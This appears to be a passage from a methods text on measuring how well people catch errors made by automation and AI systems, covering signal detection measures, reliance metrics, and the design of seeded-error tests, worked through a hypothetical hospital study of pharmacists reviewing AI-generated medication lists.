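Langer and his co-authors also apply the theory to unfair outputs, where researchers first have to decide what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example they use, in which an AI system selects 30% of female job candidates and 40% of male ones. The women's rate is 75% of the men's. If the standard requires at least 80%, an overseer who flags the result scores a hit, but if it requires only 70%, the same response is a false alarm. With ten candidates of each sex, the system would have selected three women and four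 men, so selecting one more woman would remove the difference. Anyone scoring overseers on fairness therefore has to choose, before the test begins, both the standard and how many decisions to judge as a group.

### Why a warning can raise the catch rate

Telling people to distrust a system may raise their catch rate without making them better at recognizing errors. Suppose a third reviewer, C, has a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 1, which means C is reluctant to reject outputs. C catches 31% of wrong outputs and rejects 7% of right ones. After a warning that the system makes mistakes, C's criterion falls to 0. C now catches 69% of wrong outputs but also rejects 31% of right ones, and d′ is still 1.

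For the aid with 80 right and 20 wrong outputs, the warning would lead C to catch about eight more errors but reject about 19 more right outputs, reducing C's final accuracy from about 81% to 69%. A researcher who measured only the catch rate would conclude that the warning had worked very well. Peh and colleagues warn that scoring only hits rewards suspicion, because a test-taker who rejected everything would get full marks.

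The warning could still be worthwhile if missed errors are costly enough. The criterion with the lowest expected cost is:

best c = ln[(share of right outputs × cost of rejecting one) / (share of wrong outputs × cost of accepting one)] / d′

If both mistakes are equally bad, the best criterion for C is about 1.4, but C's accuracy would then be about 81%, barely better than accepting everything. If missing an error is four times as bad as rejecting a correct output, the best criterion is 0, which is C's criterion after the warning. Whether C should be more suspicious therefore depends on how often the aid fails and how bad each kind of mistake is. Better evidence or training could improve d′, allowing C to catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs.

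Explanations can have the opposite effect and make people accept more advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But participants rejected wrong advice about equally often with and without explanations (37.7% and 40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. When most advice is right, accepting slightly more of it is enough to improve an overall score.

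### Three definitions of appropriate reliance

Signal detection theory compares how people respond to right and wrong outputs, but it does not show whether they would have known the answer without the aid. In their April 2026 review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis found three ways to handle this question.

The *traditional view*, used in ten studies, is based only on the advice and the final answer. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting right advice counts as under-reliance. The *appropriateness view*, also used in ten studies, follows Schemmer and colleagues and is based on whether people changed their own answers when they should have. The *dominance view*, used in two studies, comes from a 2023 paper by Cabitza and colleagues and is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

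Schemmer and colleagues use two measures. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) describes how often people give up a wrong answer for right advice, and *relative self-reliance* (RSR) describes how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice:

RAIR = (wrong first answers changed to match right advice) / (all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice)

RSR = (right first answers kept despite wrong advice) / (all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice)

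Both range from 0 to 1. The table shows how the three views classify every combination of first answer, advice and final answer.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | **Left out** | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | **Left out** | Beneficial under-reliance |
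| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Lowers RAIR | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Raises RAIR | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Lowers RSR | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Raises RSR | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | **Left out** | Detrimental under-reliance |
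| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | **Left out** | Beneficial reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four cases in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. With only two possible answers, the person and the AI agree from the start in these cases, so a person who keeps their answer may be following either the AI or their own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also restrict their reliance measures to disagreements.

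That makes sense for studying how advice influences people, but it removes some of the most dangerous errors. Suppose an aid gives 20 wrong outputs. Working alone, a reviewer would get eight of these cases right, and would keep six of those answers after seeing the aid's advice. On the other 12, the reviewer makes the same mistake as the aid and accepts its output. The RSR is 6/8, or 75%, but the reviewer caught only six of 20 errors, a catch rate of 30%. Someone who needs to know how many errors get through should report the catch rate, and can add the RSR to show how often the aid's advice led the reviewer to abandon a right answer.

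Researchers also use the same names for different calculations. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance in their appendix as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by all initial disagreements. Suppose a person disagrees with the AI 20 times, and the AI is wrong in four of these cases. If the person switches to the AI's answer in three of the four, over-reliance is 3/20, or 15%, even though the person followed the AI in 75% of the disagreements where it was wrong. A reader comparing over-reliance figures from different studies needs to check what each one divides by.

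### What the two measures show together

A high RSR can mean that people recognize wrong advice, or only that they rarely change their minds. In an experiment that illustrates the problem, Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

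| | Verdict only | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Switched to wrong advice (1 − RSR) | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Participants in the verdict-only group mostly stuck with their first answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. They kept 71.9% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong (their RSR) and 70.4% of their wrong answers when the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR as a sign that participants could recognize wrong advice, but they hardly distinguished it from right advice.

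The highlights may have helped a little. The gap between how often participants switched to right advice and how often they switched to wrong advice grew from about 1.5 to 8.3 points. The researchers argue that participants did not simply follow the AI more often, because RSR did not fall significantly. But that is weak evidence that RSR stayed the same. The researchers report standard errors of about 3 points for each rate, so the roughly 7-point increase in the gap would have a standard error of about 6 points if the rates vary independently. The experiment therefore does not establish that highlights made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

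The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If people become more willing to take any advice, they will switch to right advice more often, which raises RAIR, and to wrong advice more often, which lowers RSR.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) connects these measures to signal detection theory by treating right advice as the signal. Taking right advice is then a hit and taking wrong advice is a false alarm, so the hit rate (HR) is the RAIR and the false alarm rate (FAR) is 1 − RSR. If the person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are independent, final accuracy is:

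p × q + p × (1 − q) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p) × q × HR

The three terms are the cases where the person and the advice are both right, where the person resists wrong advice, and where the person accepts right advice. Their sum for the verdict-only group in the hotel experiment is 54.3%, close to the measured 53.9%.

Treating right advice rather than wrong advice as the signal reverses the sign of c but does not change d′ if both calculations use the same cases. In *Beyond AI advice*, a "liberal" criterion means readily taking advice, while in error detection it means readily rejecting outputs, so researchers should state which meaning they use.

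### Whether to ask for an answer before showing the advice

RAIR and RSR require a *sequential protocol*, in which people answer, see the advice and then give a final answer. In a *concurrent protocol*, people see the advice from the start and answer once. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used a sequential protocol and 4 used a concurrent one, including some that used both.

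A sequential protocol shows what each person thought before the AI could influence them, so researchers can tell whether a wrong final answer came from the person or from the advice. However, answering first makes people examine the case themselves, which may help them notice errors they would otherwise have missed. Designers deliberately use the same technique, called *cognitive forcing*, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance. A sequential test may therefore overestimate the catch rate in a workplace where people see the AI's output immediately.

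People may also become attached to an answer once they have given it, and then reject correct advice. Participants in the hotel experiment kept most of their answers, which fits this. But without a group that saw the advice immediately, we can't tell whether answering first was the reason.

A concurrent protocol is closer to how people usually work with automation. The students in the spacecraft simulation saw the aid's diagnosis as soon as the alarm went off, and a programmer usually reads AI-written code without first writing their own version. Researchers can still calculate the catch rate, the false alarm rate and d′ from the output, the right answer and the person's response. They can't tell what a particular person would have answered alone, but a separate group working without the aid can show how hard the cases are.

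The protocol should match the question. A researcher who wants to know how many errors will get through in a workplace should show the output at the point where workers will see it. A researcher who wants to know whether advice misleads people who would otherwise have been right needs to collect their answers before showing them the advice. Such sequential protocols become impractical when the output is long. If people had to write a report before reviewing the AI's version, they would be doing the whole job twice, and there may be several acceptable versions to compare. Raees and Papangelis note that most existing measures assume a fixed right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting, so they may not suit generative AI.

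Another option is to hide the advice from the person who answers first. *Beyond AI advice* compares ordinary advice with a setup where a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. This keeps the first person's answer independent, but nobody reviews cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake.

### Measuring diagnosis, correction and time

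A reviewer can reject a wrong output without finding the error. Reviewer B, for example, "caught" four errors by rejecting outputs at random. Asking reviewers what is wrong with each output they reject helps separate lucky rejections from real detections. The researcher should write down in advance what counts as a right answer, such as saying where the error is and why it is an error. A reviewer who rejects a faulty financial summary because they dislike its wording has not detected the wrong total in it.

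Researchers can then record how many errors a reviewer handles correctly at each stage. For example, reviewer A might reject 18 of the 20 wrong outputs, name the fault in 12 and correct 9.

| Stage | Errors | Share of all 20 | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 18 | 90% | 90% |
| Fault named | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Corrected | 9 | 45% | 75% |

Final accuracy would then be 87% instead of the 96% in the original example. The share of all errors measures how well the whole process works, and the share of the previous stage shows at which stage it fails. The table assumes that A corrected only faults A had named. But people sometimes fix a problem without understanding it, for example by restarting a system, so researchers should record diagnosis and correction separately. They should also count new errors that a correction introduces.

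*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions for successful monitoring and intervention, which can be used to investigate why a stage fails. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the person notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that the person is able to act, including having the authority and skill, and that a suitable action is feasible in the situation. For example, if radiologists recognize wrong AI findings but can't edit the reports, their correction rate will be zero even if their catch rate is high.

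In time-critical work, researchers also need to measure how long each stage takes. *Time to detection* should start when evidence of the error first becomes available, which may be after the error occurs. If a sensor fails at noon but the display looks normal until 12:05, an operator who reports the fault at 12:06 took one minute to detect it. The researcher has to define what counts as detection, such as pressing a button or saying that something is wrong. *Time to recovery* starts at the same point and ends when the system is back within its required limits. For the spacecraft, it would end when oxygen and pressure return to their normal ranges, which takes time even after the operator chooses the right repair.

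People who never detect an error have no detection time, and leaving them out of the average can make a worse group look better. Suppose three of five operators in one group detect an error after 10, 12 and 15 seconds, and the other two miss it. In a second group of five, three operators take the same times, and the other two detect the error after 40 and 50 seconds. The average detection time is about 12 seconds in the first group and 25 in the second, although more operators in the second group detected the error. A better summary is the share of people who have detected the error by each point in time. After 15 seconds, this share is 60% in both groups, and after 50 seconds it is 60% in the first and 100% in the second.

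Researchers should compare these times with the time available before harm occurs. Detecting a fault in 40 seconds is fast enough if the operator has five minutes to fix it, but not if the repair takes a minute and the oxygen runs out after 90 seconds.

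## Planning a test with deliberate errors

Researchers who plant errors know the right answers, which they need to calculate a catch rate. That rate depends on which errors they plant, how many, and what they tell participants.

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI model that reads a new patient's records and lists the medicines the patient takes. Pharmacists would check each list before doctors use it. To find out how many wrong lists they would miss, the hospital asks 120 pharmacists to review 40 lists each.

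### Where the right answers come from

The most dependable answers come from evidence that participants can't see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists on 50 breast scans from women whose cancer a biopsy had confirmed and 50 from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. The hospital could ask patients to bring in their medicine boxes and compare the boxes with pharmacy records.

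Where no such evidence exists, researchers usually rely on experts' judgment. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) used images of white blood cells that three specialists had labelled as cancerous or not. Experts make mistakes too, and even a few can distort the results. If the hospital plants eight wrong lists among each pharmacist's 40, it will collect 3,840 reviews of lists it believes are right. If the experts overlooked an error in 1% of those lists, about 38 reviews will be affected, and a pharmacist who fixes the error will lose marks.

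The hospital can make a wrong list by altering a right one, and then it knows exactly what is wrong. It can also collect the AI model's own mistakes, which are more realistic. But someone had to notice those mistakes first, so the collection will lack the ones that are hardest to see, and the catch rate will come out too high. Evans and her co-authors partly avoided this problem because some of their 50 cancers were on scans that radiologists had passed as normal a year or two before another scan revealed the disease.

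### Real or simulated automation

A live AI model makes real errors, but researchers can't control when they happen, and two participants may get different outputs for the same case. With simulated automation, researchers decide every output in advance. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), students sorted shapes while an on-screen character suggested answers. The researchers set the suggestions to be right 82% of the time in one session and 50% in another.

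For written output, a good compromise is to run the real model beforehand, check its outputs and show every participant the same saved set. This doesn't work for an autopilot or any other system that responds to its user, so testing one requires a simulator with a programmed fault.

Researchers who plant errors often place them at random, but a real model may fail mostly on cases that people also find hard, such as a patient with 20 medicines from three hospitals. If the hospital plants its errors in short, simple lists, pharmacists will probably catch more of them than they would at work.

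The choice between a sequential and a concurrent protocol also matters. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people who searched a scan before seeing the computer's cues missed fewer cancers than people who saw the cues together with the scan, and raised no more false alarms.

### Which errors to plant

The planted errors should resemble the ones the system is likely to make, in kind as well as difficulty. A pharmacist can spot a tenfold overdose on the page, but can notice a missing heart medicine only by going back to the records. If the hospital plants mostly overdoses and the model mostly leaves medicines out, the catch rate will be a poor measure of the real risk.

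A small pilot can show how visible each error is. A few pharmacists who won't take part in the study can search each list with plenty of time, knowing that it contains an error. If none of them can find the error, the records probably don't reveal it, and missing it isn't evidence of how carefully someone checked. An error that all of them see within seconds won't separate careful reviewers from careless ones.

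Task difficulty affects how much harm a wrong output does. In the first of Zhang and colleagues' two experiments, accuracy was lower after a wrong suggestion than after a right one, by about 4 percentage points for easy shapes and about 8 points for hard ones.

An error that is easy to notice may also change how people treat the outputs that follow. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants saw one, three or five AI errors, on easy or hard tasks. The researchers predicted that errors on easy tasks would put people off the AI more, because they are more surprising. How long an error stays visible matters too. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI system worse when it missed a person in more images of a sequence. That experiment measured opinions of the system,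 so it doesn't show whether longer-lasting errors are easier to catch, but researchers should at least record how long each error lasts.

When automation gets gradually worse instead of making one identifiable mistake, researchers can measure how far its reliability has to fall before people report a problem. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* does this for people inspecting smartphone screens for scratches, and sets the threshold at the drop in reliability that gives a 50% chance that a person will report a problem within a given period.

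### Why rare errors are hard to study

Suppose the hospital expects 2% of the AI model's lists to be wrong. A pharmacist would have to review 400 lists to encounter eight errors, which at five minutes per list takes more than 33 hours. If the test instead puts eight deliberate errors in 40 lists, the review takes less than three and a half hours. But a pharmacist who finds an error in every fifth list may start to check more carefully than one who finds an error in every fiftieth.

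Psychologists have studied this problem in *visual search*, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag. *Prevalence* is the share of cases that contain a target. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30% as prevalence fell from 50% to 1%.

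Evans and colleagues found a similar difference among specialists. Over nine months they slipped their 100 scans into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Counting the planted scans, about 1% of the workload showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 scans, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

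Besides the difference in prevalence, the laboratory readers knew that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because it should have been higher in the clinic. They considered the ideal experiment impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and nobody could read thousands of normal scans in a laboratory.

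The effect seems to come mainly from people becoming more reluctant to report a target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations towards saying that nothing was there, while sensitivity (d′) showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

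*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation, based on 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. If it is right, a 20-minute test could miss much of the effect, because attention may not have time to drift.

Rarity doesn't always increase misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. These experiments also tested how well people find targets in images, which is a different task from checking a medication list. More direct evidence comes from Schuler (2024). *Navigating Imperfect Automation* combined earlier experiments and found that operators cross-checked an aid's output less often as the aid became more accurate.

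### How planted errors put people on guard

Planted errors can change how well people find other errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of the ordinary trials. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T and told students afterwards where it was. This raised the overall prevalence to 25%, and students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without more false alarms. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the extra trials contained it. A test full of planted overdoses might therefore make pharmacists better at finding overdoses, but help them little in noticing when a medicine has been left out.

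Epping and colleagues saw a similar influence in a field experiment with 290 users of an app for labelling medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The app mixed in practice images with feedback, and the share of cancerous cells among these was either 20% or 50%. When it was 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms than when it was 20%.

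A test with frequent errors will therefore often overestimate both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The hospital can check this by giving a separate group 40 lists, only one of them wrong, and comparing how many people in each group catch that same error at the same position.

The timing of the errors also matters, because once pharmacists have found one, they know the AI model makes them. The hospital should start with several correct lists, vary the position of the wrong ones between participants, and report the catch rate for the first error separately. It should also avoid regular patterns that people could learn, such as an error in every fifth list.

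### What to tell participants about reliability

Participants should know what real users would know. If the hospital plans to tell staff that the AI model can make mistakes, it should tell participants the same. If it also told them that eight of the 40 lists are wrong, they could stop looking once they had found eight.

People may misjudge an aid's reliability even when they are told the true figure. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, who told each participant that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was 75% reliable for everyone. Participants who heard 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who heard 90% gave more accurate estimates.

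Knowing how rare errors are doesn't prevent people from missing them, either. Epping and colleagues analysed a laboratory experiment in which participants knew the share of cancerous cells before each block of images. When the share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking a majority vote of seven people slightly increased the misses, because most individuals were wrong about these cells.

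Information about reliability may matter most early on. Schuler told some participants, but not others, how likely an alarm, or its absence, was to be correct. Those who were told adjusted their behaviour slightly faster, which could affect a large part of the results in a short test.

Researchers also have to decide whether to tell participants after each case if they were right. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the low-prevalence effect was larger with such feedback, possibly because people kept hearing that they had been right to report nothing. A pharmacist at work seldom learns immediately whether a decision was right, so the hospital should wait until the end to give feedback, and then show participants which lists were wrong.

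### Three comparisons on the same cases

A catch rate of 55% could mean that automation makes people careless, or that the errors are hard to find. To tell these apart, the hospital needs pharmacists who work without the AI model. It also needs the AI model's results without a pharmacist, to see whether the review improves them. All three conditions should cover the same patients, because otherwise one may get easier cases.

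Many studies don't test the automation on its own. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration, includes 1,955 comparisons between people with AI and people without it. On average, people did about half a standard deviation better with AI. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone. In these, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. An earlier analysis by the same research group, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), had found a smaller loss. People who were better than the AI tended to improve when they used it, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

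The comparison with unaided people matters just as much when measuring how well people catch errors. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected more automation failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they worked manually.

A pharmacist who compiles a patient's list and later reviews the AI model's version will remember the case. To avoid this, the hospital can use two groups of pharmacists, or have each pharmacist compile lists unaided for half the patients and review AI lists for the other half, swapping the halves between pharmacists.

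### How reliable an aid has to be to help

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 comparisons of aided and unaided people from 16 studies, producing the well-known estimate that an aid below about 70% reliability is worse than none. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line through the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

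Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They dropped several studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided people, added three others and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the line was:

benefit in standard deviations = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

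The estimated benefit of an aid is zero at about 65% reliability, with a 95% interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar flight simulations in which the aid supported a secondary task. Without those two studies, there would be no crossover from benefit to harm to estimate. In the remaining data, an aid that was only 67% reliable helped people a great deal in an artificial search task.

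Newer experiments don't show a sharp limit at 70% either. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, the 82% reliable aid improved accuracy on hard shapes. An aid that was right half the time slowed people down but did not make them significantly less accurate than they were without an aid. In *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, Xu, Ma and colleagues found that a vehicle recognition aid saved time and effort at 90% reliability and still helped people at 70%.

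The reliability figure also depends on which cases researchers count. One study in the analysis by Rein and colleagues used an aid that detected only 40% of the events it was meant to find, but was 95% reliable because in most cases nothing happened and the aid correctly stayed silent. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with an air traffic control tool that warns of conflicts between aircraft. The tool passed their 65% mark if they counted every harmless pair of aircraft as a success, and failed if they counted none.

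The 70% estimate is therefore a reasonable warning that a poor aid can do harm, but it can't replace a comparison with unaided people on the task in question.

### How many people and how many errors

If each person meets only one error, every participant contributes a single yes or no. Suppose researchers want to compare two displays, and the true catch rates are 40% and 60%. The usual formula for the number of people per group is:

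n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, and p is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The formula gives about 97 people per group. To distinguish catch rates of 50% and 60%, researchers would need about 388 per group.

Small tests can also make people look safer than they are. If participants catch all 30 errors in a test, their true miss rate could still be almost 10%, because a rate that high would produce no misses about 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of errors gives this upper limit approximately. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 independent errors with no misses.

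Giving each person several errors yields more data, but less than the total suggests, because a careful pharmacist will tend to catch most of them and a careless one will tend to miss most. The *intraclass correlation* measures how similar results from the same person are, from 0 for no more alike than results from different people to 1 for identical. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision:

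effective sample size = total errors / [1 + (errors per person − 1) × intraclass correlation]

The 120 pharmacists review eight errors each, or 960 in total. With an intraclass correlation of .2, these give the same precision as 960 / 2.4 = 400 independent observations. The table shows how the precision changes with the number of errors, for a correction rate of 55%.

| Errors per pharmacist | Total errors | Effective sample size | 95% margin |
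|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | ±9 points |
| 4 | 480 | 300 | ±6 points |
| 8 | 960 | 400 | ±5 points |
| 16 | 1,920 | 480 | ±4 points |

Increasing the number of errors from eight to 16 would add little precision and make errors even more common. Doubling the number of pharmacists would raise the effective sample size to 800.

These figures cover only variation between pharmacists. If everyone reviews the same eight wrong lists, the results may depend heavily on those eight. The hospital should prepare a larger pool, perhaps 80 wrong lists, and give each pharmacist a different selection.

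Researchers should also decide before the test whose data to exclude, and avoid basing that decision on how people perform when the output is wrong. To remove people who weren't engaging in the task, Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 students in their first experiment who were right less than half the time when the 82% reliable aid gave a wrong suggestion on a hard shape. In a study of error catching, the same rule would remove the people who miss the most errors.

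### What the pharmacist study finds

Suppose the hospital runs its study with eight wrong lists among each pharmacist's 40. Of the 960 errors, the pharmacists detect 672 (70%), identify what is wrong in 576 (60%) and correct 528 (55%). They also wrongly change 5% of the right lists. A second group of pharmacists compiles lists for the same patients without the AI model and gets 85% right, both where the AI's list was right and where it was wrong.

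| | AI list right | AI list wrong | All lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model alone | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Pharmacists alone | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Pharmacists reviewing AI lists | 95% | 55% | 87% |

Pharmacists with the AI model have higher overall accuracy than either the model alone or unaided pharmacists, so the hospital might conclude that the review works. But on the wrong lists, they score 30 points lower than unaided pharmacists. This loss is not visible in the overall figure because right lists are four times as common. A 10-point gain on 80% of the lists adds 8 points, and a 30-point loss on the other 20% subtracts 6, for a net gain of 2 points.

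If 25% of the AI lists were wrong, the gain and the loss would cancel out, so the crossover for this task would be 75% reliability, provided that the pharmacists handled each kind of list as well as before. A smaller loss on wrong lists would lower the crossover, which is one reason to expect it to differ between tasks.

Counting the errors lost at each stage shows where the hospital should look for improvements. Of the 432 errors left uncorrected, pharmacists never detected 288, detected but didn't understand 96, and understood but failed to correct 48. Better correction tools could help with only the last 48.

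The hospital then has to apply the results to a 2% error rate. Among 10,000 lists, 200 would be wrong, and the pharmacists would correct 55% of these, leaving 90 errors. They would also wrongly change 5% of the 9,800 correct lists, which adds 490 new errors.

Both numbers would probably change if pharmacists became more reluctant to reject a list because errors were rare. Their detection rate of 70% and false alarm rate of 5% correspond to a d′ of about 2.2. If their false alarm rate fell to 1% and d′ stayed the same, they would detect about 44% of the errors. If they still corrected the same share of the errors they detected, about 130 errors would remain.

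| Per 10,000 lists, 200 of them wrong | AI errors left | New errors | Wrong lists in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model alone | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| With review, same rates as in the test | 90 | 490 | 580 |
| With review, pharmacists more reluctant | about 130 | 98 | about 230 |

In both projections, the review leaves more wrong lists than the AI model alone. At the rates measured in the test, review would reduce the number of wrong lists only if more than about 8% of the AI lists were wrong. Review could still be worthwhile if the AI model's errors are more dangerous than the ones pharmacists introduce, so the hospital should record how serious each error is. It should also find out why pharmacists change correct lists, because preventing those changes may help patients more than raising the catch rate.

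### Testing whether trust predicts correction

The hospital can use the same data to find out whether trust ratings would have identified the pharmacists who correct errors. It should ask for the ratings after pharmacists have tried a few correct lists but before the first planted error, because ratings given at the end may reflect the errors they noticed.

For each wrong list, the result is 1 if the pharmacist corrected it and 0 if not. A suitable model is a logistic regression:

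log odds of correction = a + b × trust + pharmacist effect + list effect

The pharmacist effect allows for some pharmacists being better than others at the same level of trust, and the list effect allows for some errors being harder than others. A negative b means that pharmacists with more trust in the AI model correct fewer errors. The hospital should also check whether including trust improves predictions for pharmacists whose results were not used to fit the statistical model.

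The analysis also has to include the right lists. Suppose the 60 pharmacists with the highest trust ratings correct 50% of wrong lists and wrongly change 3% of right ones, while the other 60 correct 60% and wrongly change 7%. Lower trust would be associated with more correction, although the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. But overall accuracy would be 87.6% for the more trusting group and 86.4% for the less trusting one. Choosing the less trusting pharmacists as reviewers would mean that more wrong lists are corrected, but also that more right lists are wrongly changed.

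Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Merritt and colleagues found no evidence that people who adjusted their trust in response to changes in an aid's reliability were better at identifying its failures.

A study with 120 people has 80% power to detect a correlation of about .25 between trust and correction. Testing each pharmacist on only eight errors also measures their skill imprecisely, which shrinks the observed correlation. With an intraclass correlation of .2, a true correlation of −.30 would appear as about −.24. If trust affected error catching only through dependence, the correlation would be −.075, and detecting it would take about 1,400 people. If the hospital finds a correlation near zero, it can rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

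## Tests of whether operators notice failures

The pharmacists in the hospital example know when to check, because each list is waiting for them. Pilots and plant operators often get no prompt. The automation runs in the background while they do something else, and when it fails, a gauge may drift without setting off an alarm. A test of this kind of work has to measure both whether people look at the automation in time and whether they recognize a failure when they see it.

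*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a 1989 experiment in which Thackray and Touchstone gave people a simulated air traffic control task. An automated aid helped them resolve potential collisions, but failed twice in a two-hour session. The researchers expected participants to overlook the failures, but they responded to both, slowly to the first and faster to the second. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh thought participants noticed the failures partly because they had only one task, whereas incident reports linked complacency to pilots who were doing many things at once.

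### A flight simulation with one automated task

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a flight simulation with three tasks. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first of the 1993 paper's two experiments, with 24 adults. The simulation is still in use, and Ranes and colleagues studied Army aviators on a later version of it.

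Participants do two of the tasks by hand. They use a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, and they switch pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The automation does the third task, which is to watch four gauges.

Each gauge has a pointer that normally wavers around the middle. Sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one of the pointers shifts away from the middle. If the automation detects this fault, it turns on a red light and corrects the fault in four seconds. If the automation fails, the green "OK" light stays on. The participant then has ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer and press the key for that gauge, after which the simulation resets the pointer.

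Every failure is a seeded error with a known start time, so the researchers can calculate the catch rate and detection time from the log of key presses. The design reveals little about the later stages of error management, because participants don't have to work out what caused the fault and can correct it with a single key.

Participants first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The researchers then told them that the gauges would be automated and that they should focus on the other two tasks. They warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Each person completed four 30-minute sessions, and the automation shut down for the last 20 minutes of the fourth.

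### Constant and variable reliability

Reliability here means the share of gauge faults that the automation detected. It stayed constant at either 87.5% or 56.25% for half the participants and alternated between these levels every ten minutes for the other half. The table shows how many faults the automation missed for each participant before the shutdown.

| Reliability | Participants | Faults left per ten minutes | Faults left in 100 minutes |
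|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Constant, low | 6 | 7 | 70 |
| Variable | 12 | 2 or 7 | 45 |

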